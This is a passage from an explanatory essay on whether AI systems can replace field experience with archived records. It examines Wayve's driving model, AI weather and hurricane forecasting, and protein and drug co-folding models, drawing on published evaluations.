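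The result with a different robot is harder to explain by near-copies in the training data. π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80% of the time. The arms are larger than those in the laundry recordings and stand in different positions, so the model had to move them differently. Expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, had about the same success rate when they first tried the job on these arms. The model's result is impressive, though the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

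### Driving in a new country

Self-driving cars are the standard example of AI learning slowly from real-world use, and Narayanan and Kapoor used them to argue for a speed limit on AI deployment. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has usually mapped a new city's streets in detail and tested its cars there with trained staff at the wheel before carrying passengers without a driver.

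Wayve, a British company, is trying to avoid most of this. It trains one model on driving data from many countries and supplies it to carmakers. The model uses the car's own sensors and computer, without detailed maps. Wayve (2025) says it aims to build a single model that works across continents, vehicles and driving cultures.

Wayve's driving model had its first large test in a new country in the United States. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, after which the model's performance there approached its performance in the UK. Driving 500 hours would take a person about 16 months at an hour a day. A British driver visiting the United States adapts much faster, but 500 hours is very little compared with the two decades the industry has spent on the problem.

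The model learned different traffic rules during some of those hours. American drivers can often turn right at a red light after stopping, whereas British drivers have to wait even when turning left. The right answer depends on the place, as it did with the two hospitals' warning thresholds, but road signs and markings usually show which country the car is in. Wayve also found that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone.

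Wayve reported even faster progress in Japan. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) says the system completed its first drives on the first day. According to EVMagz, performance doubled within a month with only 1% local data, and after three months Wayve had a model for all its markets, with Japanese data making up 2% of the total. Cars drive on the left in both Japan and Britain, which may have helped.

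The percentages for the local effort are small, but they can't be converted into hours without the total. One percent of 50,000 hours is 500 hours, and one percent of a million is 10,000. Wayve measured the doubling with an internal metric, so outsiders can't tell whether the car went from needing help every mile to every two miles, or from every thousand miles to every two thousand. The doubling does show that local data was still useful after the first day.

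The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, says the company has now driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities, meaning without fine-tuning for a particular city beforehand. Under that definition, the training data could still include some driving from the city. Slides about Wayve by Simone Fabris distinguish cities that were entirely absent from the training data, such as Varese in Italy, from others for which partners had supplied a little data, such as Seattle. The Varese drives are better evidence of generalization, but the training data covers more than 70 countries, so even an absent city may closely resemble one that was included.

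All these figures come from Wayve or its investors. If they are right, broad training has greatly reduced the local data that a driving system needs to become competent in a new place. Competence on a test drive is much easier to show than safety without a driver. A company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its system causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. A thousand cars each driving 200 miles a day would take about four years to cover that distance. Running the same model everywhere helps because the company can combine miles from every city, provided that driving in one city is good evidence about driving in the others.

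Driving systems have also failed in rare events, in ways their developers didn't foresee. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi tried to pull over to the kerb, which is a sensible response to most minor collisions, but the woman was under the car and it dragged her about 20 feet.

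California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. By then, Cruise had updated the software on all 950 of its cars so that they would stay in place after a similar collision. Every car received the correction without needing a crash of its own, whereas human drivers usually learn from their own experience.

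## Weather forecasting from archived observations

Weather agencies have recorded the atmosphere for decades, so a new forecasting model can learn from storms and heatwaves from before it was built. A company that makes driving software, by contrast, has to send cars out to learn what happens on the road. The agencies' data is an archived outcome record, a store of past situations and what happened next. Models trained on such records now often beat systems that scientists spent decades improving, and one of them outperformed the other forecasting systems in its first hurricane season.

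### Six hours at a time

Traditional forecasting systems use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern air, heat and moisture. Scientists improve these systems by finding better models and approximations, and a longer record of past weather doesn't directly make them more accurate. A learned model, however, gets its accuracy from that record. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model from Google DeepMind.

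1. The model takes in the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state consists of 227 quantities, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for each of about a million points on a grid.
2. It predicts the state six hours ahead.
3. It treats that prediction as the new current state and predicts the next six hours. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast.

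Each round applies the same learned function f:

state in six hours = f(current state, state six hours ago)

Training adjusted GraphCast's weights to reduce the squared error between its forecasts from past dates and the weather that followed. The forecasts were one step long at first and increased to 12 steps, or three days, because a small error in one step carries over into the next.

GraphCast's training data covered 1979 to 2017, or about 57,000 weather states at six-hour intervals. Training took about four weeks, whereas a system that learned only from its own live forecasts would need 39 years to collect as many states.

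### An archive that older forecasts helped to make

The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To reconstruct a given moment, ECMWF runs a short forecast with a physics-based model and corrects it towards measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, a process called data assimilation. Instruments have never covered the whole atmosphere, so the forecast fills in the places without measurements.

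ERA5 was therefore produced partly by the kind of system that AI models now compete with. Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center, makes this point in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). GraphCast's developers could use the archive instead of running years of trial forecasts only because other people had already spent decades observing and forecasting the weather.

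It also contains errors. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their main evaluation because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

### The first scores

Researchers compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's main single forecast and the most accurate in the world at the time. The test used weather from 2018, which GraphCast hadn't trained on, and covered 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and forecast range. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of them. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately from 18 hours to almost five days ahead, although it hadn't been trained specifically on cyclones.

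Part of this advantage might have come from blurring. A model trained to minimize squared error tends to blur its forecasts when the weather is hard to predict, because a vague storm in roughly the right area produces less error than a sharp one in the wrong place. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount most reduced their errors, and GraphCast still had lower error on 88% of the comparisons.

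DeepMind's next model, GenCast, produced an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reported that the model beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. The model produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

### Live data and trial runs

Neither result showed that the models were ready for daily use. ERA5 isn't available in time for a live forecast, and some of its states use observations made up to nine hours after the time they describe. GraphCast's developers chose start times at which ERA5 used only three hours of later observations, as HRES did.

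In live use, a model starts from the state that an agency's current assimilation system produces. That system differs from the one that made ERA5, so developers usually fine-tune the model on past operational data. ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), learns from both ERA5 and operational data, according to the data catalogue *ECMWF AIFS ENS forecast*. The US weather service made its main AI model by fine-tuning one from Google DeepMind, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*.

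This fine-tuning is local calibration, and agencies have to repeat it. ECMWF (2026) told its users that upgrading the physics-based system will very probably require upgrading AIFS too, because the upgrade changes the data AIFS starts from. The fine-tuning also uses stored data, so it needs a second archive rather than a long period of live forecasting.

Agencies nevertheless ran the models live before relying on them. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS produced forecasts four times a day from October 2023 but became operational only in February 2025. That makes roughly 2,000 trial forecasts. Six months later, ECMWF still had to release a new version to correct a problem with its rainfall forecasts.

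An ensemble version of AIFS followed in July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that it beats physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, though it runs at a lower resolution. ECMWF continues to run its physics-based system alongside it, and AIFS still gets its starting data from conventional assimilation.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced its own operational AI models in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), early results showed that the AI ensemble's forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than those of the physics-based ensemble. A hybrid of the two beat both. The two kinds of model probably make somewhat different errors, which would be a good reason to keep the physics-based one.

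### Two hurricane seasons

Hurricanes are a demanding test because they are rare and a wrong forecast can kill people. The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its operations in 2025, including a new one from Google DeepMind. After each season, the Center compares every forecast with its best estimate of where the storm went and how strong it was. It measures skill against a simple statistical baseline that uses past storms and the current one's recent behaviour:

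skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares official storm forecasts with DeepMind's model. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts missed the storm's position by 53 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72%, meaning their error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, so the baseline's error must have been about 190 nautical miles.

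| | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Track | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours |
| Intensity | Official forecasts better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal | DeepMind the best single model to 48 hours, then behind physics-based hurricane models |

The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's model for much of the season, so the model sometimes beat people who had already seen its output. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific storms, for which the model's forecasts weren't available.

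AI hurricane forecasting comes about as close to working as soon as it is deployed as any case in medicine or law. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says the model came "out of the gate in first place", whereas new models usually take years to refine.

The model's lead in predicting tracks grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by 6 September it was beating the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity it was about level with the official forecasts, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did best. These figures probably depend mostly on Pacific storms, because the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year came in October. The Center published its 2025 verification in March 2026, so its 2026 figures are probably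 still months away.

Three people involved in evaluating the model also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on it: John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who co-wrote the verification report, and James Franklin, a former Hurricane Center branch chief who supplied Lowry's figures. Outsiders can check their work fairly easily, though, since everyone can see where a hurricane went. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) cites a preliminary analysis by McNoldy of the 2025 Atlantic storms, in which the average five-day error was 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the main US physics-based model.

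### How forecasters came to trust the model

Developers could test the model a good deal before its first live season by running it on archived storms that it hadn't trained on. The Hurricane Center also tested its AI tools with partners before using any of them for operational decisions. Its science officer, Wallace Hogsett, explains in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that forecasters then began to use the tools as they gained experience during the season.

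In October 2025 the forecasters took a considerable risk by relying on the model when they predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen from Category 1, the weakest class of hurricane, to Category 5, the strongest. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, writes that the Center had never made such a forecast so early in a hurricane's life. Melissa struck Jamaica about three days later as a Category 5.

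A year later, the National Hurricane Center's forecasters relied on the model from the first advisory for Hurricane Isaias, while many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different track. Isaias came ashore in Florida as a Category 2, as the Center had forecast. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* attributes the forecasters' confidence largely to their experience with the model, and also to their having helped train it. Training on the archive had made the model accurate before the 2025 season began, but the forecasters relied on it this heavily only after watching its live forecasts for about a season.

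Forecasts need to be steady as well as accurate. A county can't sensibly plan an evacuation if the predicted landfall jumps back and forth every six hours, so the Center deliberately gives up a little accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii in September 2026, but Lowry found that its forecasts at first jumped around much more than the official one. During Isaias, the AI models were steadier than the physics-based ones. An archive of past weather contains nothing about how a county plans an evacuation, so forecasters have to supply that knowledge.

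### Broad training and the target record

GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from past records, with no broader pretraining. Its success shows that archived records can be enough to train a forecasting model, but it is weak evidence that general knowledge can replace field experience.

Microsoft's Aurora comes closer to testing that. Its developers first pretrained it on many kinds of atmospheric data. *MAUSAM* (2025) lists ERA5, another reconstruction of past weather, forecasts from several physics-based systems, climate simulations and air-quality data. The developers then fine-tuned it separately for tasks such as forecasting weather, air quality, ocean waves and hurricanes. Pretraining took a lot of computing power, but according to *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), fine-tuning takes much less and typically needs little data. After fine-tuning for ten-day weather,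 Aurora beat both ECMWF's physics-based system and GraphCast on more than 91% of targets.

In *FlowDA* (2026), other researchers adapted Aurora to data assimilation, a different task from forecasting. For one version, they trained only 37 million parameters, about 3% of the number in the full model.

Aurora supports the weak version of the claim, because broad pretraining reduced the data that each new task required. But the pretraining was broad only within one science, since all the listed data concerns the atmosphere. Much of that data came from physics-based models, and Aurora still needed examples of each task.

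Hurricane intensity forecasts show how much such examples can matter. Models that learn only from global weather data predict hurricane tracks well, because large air currents steer the storms, but they consistently underestimate the storms' strength. The strongest winds occur in a narrow ring around the eye, which a coarse global grid can't represent well. ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but Lowry describes the ECMWF model's intensity forecasts as worse than a simple average of past storms.

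DeepMind's model also trained on a separate record of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, which Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes as curated by experts. In KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Kate Musgrave, another co-author of DeepMind's paper, who evaluates such models at Colorado State University, credits that record for the model's skill at predicting intensity. The two models differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the record's effect. But ECMWF had a similar result with a second, small model, introduced in August 2026 to correct AIFS's estimates of storm strength. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction works only with the single forecast, and forecasters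 rely more on the ensemble.

### Weather that isn't in the archive

The worst storm a city ever faces may be stronger than any on record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) calls plausible but unobserved extreme events "gray swans."

In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all cyclones of Category 3 and above from the ERA5 weather dataset, trained the model FourCastNet on the rest, and tested it on real Category 5 storms. The model forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on the full dataset, but it had not learned from weaker storms how strong a cyclone can become, and it couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately.

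Versions of the model trained without the strong storms from only one ocean basin showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This is encouraging for efforts to pool lessons from many sites. A city may not need a record of its own worst storm if the archive contains a similar one from another ocean.

AI weather models have trouble with storms that behave unusually, as well as with unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly.

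Researchers disagree about whether AI or physics-based models better predict record-breaking heat. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models predict record-breaking extremes better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) reports the opposite for heat over land. AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble in every region and at every forecast range considered, and missed fewer records. Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared single forecasts with different objectives.

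Suppose a town's record is 42°C, and tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 38°C or 44°C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 41°C, so a model that minimizes this error will not predict a record. An ensemble from an equally well-informed model would put about half its forecasts at 44°C, giving about a 50% chance of a record. The first model misses this chance because its developers trained it to produce a single forecast that minimizes squared error, and they can change that objective without observing any new heatwaves.

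Wessel and colleagues' argument is persuasive for heat, but it doesn't refute the findings of the cyclone experiment. A record temperature in one town is often unremarkable in another, so the archive probably contains many similar days. In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet was trained without any storms of Category 3 or above from any region.

Newer ensembles also do well on cyclones that resemble those in the archive. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 cyclones and found that the versions for live use beat ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. But even after fine-tuning on live data, they still predicted a range of storm strengths close to ERA5's.

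### When an archive can stand in for practice

Weather forecasting has four advantages that help explain why archived records replaced so much field experience.

1. **The records are dense.** ERA5 covers the whole globe, several times a day, for decades. It is much thinner on the most violent storms, and the models are weaker there.
2. **Outcomes arrive quickly and are hard to dispute.** A five-day forecast can be checked on the fifth day. A lawyer may wait two years to learn whether a strategy worked, and even then other lawyers may disagree about why.
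3. **The rules stay the same.** Climate change makes some extremes more common, but air obeyed the same physics in 1979 as it does now. Pooled hospital records are dense too, but hospitals can change whom they admit and how they treat them.
4. **The forecast doesn't change what it predicts.** A warning may empty a town, but the hurricane still arrives. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured protein structures, shares this advantage, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't alter it.

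Hospital predictions often lack the fourth advantage. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, the nurses act on the prediction, and she recovers. The archive now contains a patient with alarming readings who survived. If the next model trains on many such cases without data on the nurses' response, it may learn that those readings are fairly safe.

A patient's records contain only the treatment she received, so they can't show how she would have done on another one. A weather model doesn't need that kind of information because it forecasts the weather rather than choosing how to change it. An AI system that chooses treatments or legal strategies has to predict the effects of its choices, and old records may not contain enough cases in which someone chose differently.

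## Protein structures learned from a public archive

Biologists built the public archive of protein structures one molecule at a time, and a difficult entry could take years of laboratory work. AI models trained on it can now predict the shapes of many proteins without a new experiment, but they are much less reliable at predicting how a new drug will attach to a protein.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. A small pocket in myoglobin holds a molecule containing iron, and the pocket's shape lets oxygen attach to the iron and come off again. A program predicts where a protein's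 atoms go from its string of letters.

Measuring a protein's shape is much harder than reading its letters. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* explains that a laboratory has to make enough of the protein, purify it, find the right conditions for preparing a sample and then collect good data, and that the work can fail at any of these stages. When the paper was published, laboratories had deposited more than 50,000 structures of human proteins, but these covered only 35% of human proteins, and often only a fragment of each.

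### Seven structures in 1971

In the 1960s, researchers who wanted to share a structure had to mail boxes of punched cards or magnetic tape. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* recounts how, at a 1971 meeting, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host a common archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The Protein Data Bank opened that October with seven structures. Depositing a structure was voluntary at first, but journals later made it a condition of publication. By 2022 the archive held nearly 200,000 structures.

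Few other trades require their members to publish what they learn. A law firm that finds a clever way to settle a dispute usually has to keep it confidential.

### How AlphaFold 2 used the archive

Biologists had tried to calculate how proteins fold from physics alone, but this proved very difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The alternative was to use evolutionary evidence. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves.

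Suppose a protein has a positively charged amino acid at position 20 that touches a negatively charged one at position 75, so the two attract. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two will repel, and the protein may no longer hold together unless position 75 becomes positive. The two positions therefore often change together in the versions of the protein that survive. A program that compares thousands of versions from different species can use this pattern to infer that the positions are close, even though they are 55 places apart in the chain.

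AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2020, used this clue together with the archive.

1. It searched databases for related sequences and lined them up.
2. It looked up known structures of related proteins, if there were any.
3. A neural network combined these to estimate how each pair of amino acids was arranged.
4. A second part of the network turned the estimates into positions in space, and the program ran the result through the network again to refine it.

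The network learned to predict protein structures from those in the Protein Data Bank, a fairly small set of expensive measurements. It also drew on an enormous number of cheap sequences whose structures nobody had to measure in a laboratory. These sequences helped the network in some of the ways that broad pretraining helps a language model, although they all came from biology.

### A test with sealed answers

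Since 1994, researchers have tested such programs every two years in a contest called Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Contestants submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest as doubly blind, because the contestants don't know the answers and the assessors don't know who made which prediction.

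The main score, GDT_TS, comes from laying the prediction over the measured structure and counting how many amino acids are in nearly the right place:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the share of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ is the share within two, and so on. If the shares are 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the score is 85%.

At the 2020 CASP14 contest, AlphaFold 2 had an average score of 88% over 96 targets. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms in the protein's backbone, roughly the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the contest, found many of the predictions essentially indistinguishable from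 the experimental structures.

CASP is unusually close to a field trial because contestants do the same task biologists use AlphaFold 2 for, which is predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. The bar exam, by comparison, does not test work with clients. Laboratories determine the CASP structures independently, so predictions can be compared with a known answer. The structures are also unpublished when the predictions are made, so no model can have trained on them.

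Few professions could hold such a contest. A lawyer can try only one strategy in a case, so assessors would have no withheld result against which to judge the others. Medicine could hold one for some diagnoses, for example using scans from patients with unpublished biopsy results, but this would test only the reading of the scan.

Biologists still wanted to see AlphaFold 2 work on their own problems. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* attributes the program's wide adoption to extensive testing, first in contests like CASP and then in many studies that applied it to new problems. CASP also can't include proteins whose structures no laboratory has managed to measure, which are often the ones for which a prediction would be most useful.

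### Drugs that resemble earlier drugs

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a drug company wants to know the position and orientation, or pose, that a candidate molecule will take. Biologists call a small molecule that attaches to a protein a ligand. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together, which researchers call co-folding. On PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, it placed about 81% of ligands within two ångströms of the measured pose, compared with 38% for the best earlier AI method.

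Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, suspected that many of these test cases were too similar to the training data. They collected 2,600 complexes (proteins with ligands attached) that laboratories had released after the models' training cutoff in September 2021, and called the collection Runs N' Poses. They then compared each complex with the training data:

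similarity = pocket coverage × overlap of the ligand poses

Pocket coverage is how much of the binding pocket the two complexes share. Ligand overlap counts the space that the ligands fill and the placement of their chemical features. If a training complex shares 80% of the pocket and its ligand's pose overlaps by half, the similarity is 40 out of 100.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested four models, including AlphaFold 3, and all did worse on complexes less similar to their training data. This was hard to see on the PoseBusters benchmark because 87% of its complexes had similarity scores above 50. The researchers also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusting it slightly. On familiar cases, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they measured only the distance from the correct pose. The comparison favored copying, because they needed the right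 answer to choose which complex to copy, but it suggests that a good deal of AlphaFold 3's success required little understanding of chemistry.

The unfamiliar cases were not inherently harder. A conventional physics-based program, given the protein in exactly the right shape, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar ligands. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket but often failed to place the ligand correctly inside it when the pose was new.

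AlphaFold 2 did much better on unfamiliar proteins, probably because protein sequences are a record of which variations survived billions of evolutionary trials. No such record exists for drug molecules, so co-folding models have to learn how these bind mostly from measured structures. AlphaFold 2 also does worse on proteins that have no known relatives.

More data of the same kind may not improve predictions on unfamiliar cases. Boltz-2, an open model, was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor. The new entries made more of the test cases familiar, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on those that remained unfamiliar.

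A large test on a single protein gave a more favourable result. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* used unpublished structures of Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. AlphaFold 3 put 94% of the ligands in the right area of the protein, compared with 83% for a conventional program, and it often found accurate poses for ligands unlike those in its training data. But the archive already contained structures of Mac1, so only the ligands were new. *MIRAGE* (2026) found a similar pattern in predictions of how strongly a ligand binds. Models were more accurate when they had trained on related proteins, but familiar ligands didn't help. A company may therefore get good predictions for a well-studied protein, but will probably get worse ones for an entirely new protein.

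### Removing the binding site

If a model has learned why a ligand binds, its prediction should change when the cause of binding is removed. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in CDK2's binding pocket.

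The researchers tested three altered versions of the protein. In the first, they replaced every amino acid that touched ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that had held ATP in place. In the second, they replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should have filled the pocket. In the third, they replaced each one with an amino acid that has very different properties. Four co-folding models still tended to put ATP in or near its original position, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's.

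Because CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, the researchers repeated the test with a complex that wasn't, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. The predictions from three of the four models again barely changed. The researchers then altered 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly stayed the same after each kind of change.

The expected answers here come from physical reasoning rather than experiments on the altered proteins, but it is hard to see how ATP could fit into a pocket full of phenylalanine. One likely cause of the models' errors is that the archive contains mostly successes. A laboratory that tries to image a drug bound in a protein's pocket but finds the pocket empty has little to deposit, so the models train on few examples of molecules that don't bind. The models also can't leave the ligand out, so they have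 to place it somewhere.

A chemist could tolerate these errors if the model reliably flagged them. Each prediction comes with a confidence score, but Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, found the scores of limited use across seven models. Each model made 25 predictions for every complex. When only some of the 25 were correct, choosing the one with the highest confidence score gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random.

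Broster and colleagues' measure of agreement among the 25 predictions separated correct from incorrect top predictions better than the confidence score did, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.76. Checking agreement takes only computing time, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time, such as placing ATP in a pocket that no longer exists.

### Newer models

Two open models from 2026, Protenix-v1 and ESMFold2, have caught up with AlphaFold 3 on ordinary cases but not on unfamiliar ones. The table gives success rates from *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026). FoldBench is a general benchmark, and the last column covers only the low-similarity cases from Runs N' Poses.

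| Model | FoldBench | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |

The percentages in the last column suggest a set of only about 90 complexes, so the gap between AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 may be a single complex. The drop between the columns is much too large to be chance. Jang and colleagues combined what several models had computed about each complex, which raised ESMFold2 to 28.9%, the same as AlphaFold 3.

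A private model seems to have done much better. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced that its system IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses. Dubach, a blogger, reports 50% accuracy for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. If these results are right, better methods or data can overcome much of the problem, though a chemist with an unfamiliar target would still get a wrong pose half the time.

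Isomorphic hasn't published IsoDDE's method, so nobody outside the company can say whether the improvement came from new techniques or private data. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University calls IsoDDE a major advance and suspects that the company did something new. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much those structures contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data.

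### Training on structures that companies keep secret

The drug companies AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda tested the value of private data more openly. AlQuraishi's laboratory had led the development of OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3. The companies jointly fine-tuned it on structures from their own drug projects, in a network run by the Berlin company Apheris.

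According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the Protein Data Bank now holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. The five companies had over 20,000 private structures between them but didn't want to show them to one another, so they used federated learning, which sends the model to the data. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how it worked.

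1. Each company ran a copy of OpenFold3 on its own computers and trained it on its own structures for ten steps.
2. It sent the resulting update to the model, about two gigabytes of numbers, to a central server. The structures stayed where they were.
3. The server combined the five updates and sent the result back, and the companies started the next round from there.

This ran for about a month on 80 high-end processors. Before that, the companies had to agree on a common format and quality standard because each had been recording structures in its own way.

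They tested the model on 1,056 held-back private structures. Inc. Russia reports that it predicted more than half of them with high accuracy, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3 and about 40% for Boltz-2. The model also beat every version that a single company had trained alone, so the companies learned something useful from one another's projects.

These results come from the organizers and haven't been peer reviewed, and independent researchers can't freely test the model. The test structures came from the same five companies as the training data. Chemists usually improve a drug by making many small changes to one molecule, so some test structures may closely resemble training structures, although the companies agreed on a way to divide the data to limit this. A company would still benefit from the model, because its next molecule usually resembles its last one. But the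 test doesn't show how well the model would do on a protein that none of the five had worked on.

The gain suggests that the public archive had too few structures of the right kind. Academic laboratories mostly study proteins because they are scientifically interesting, while drug companies repeatedly measure the same protein with slightly different candidate drugs attached. Those measurements came from decades of work in the field. The companies had recorded them, unlike much of what a wholesaler's clerk knows, but earlier models lacked them because the companies kept them secret for commercial reasons.

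### After the structure

Even a perfect prediction of the pose leaves most questions about a drug open. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* points out that real proteins vibrate and move in water full of ions, while a predicted structure is static. The structure also doesn't directly show how tightly the drug binds. Four drug companies are now training a shared model to predict this, using both structures and measurements of binding strength.

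A drug can bind its target tightly and still fail. The liver may break it down before it gets there, or it may also attach to a protein in the heart. Apheris' *Secure AI collaboration will fine-tune OpenFold3 with proprietary data* attributes 40–45% of clinical trial failures to toxicity and to how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. The target may also matter less to the disease than expected, in which case a drug that works as designed still won't help the patient.

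Companies test a drug by giving it to people, first to small groups to look for harm and then to larger ones to see whether it works. When Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, its own drugs had not yet entered clinical trials, and Dubach wrote that American regulators had never approved a drug discovered by AI. A better structural model could help companies choose better molecules for trials, but a trial of a drug for a slow disease still takes years because researchers have to follow patients as the disease progresses.

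Some harms are too rare for trials to find. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Doctors will probably discover the side effect after the drug is on sale, and only if somebody connects a patient's illness with the drug and reports it.

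## What AI laboratories' purchases of expert data show

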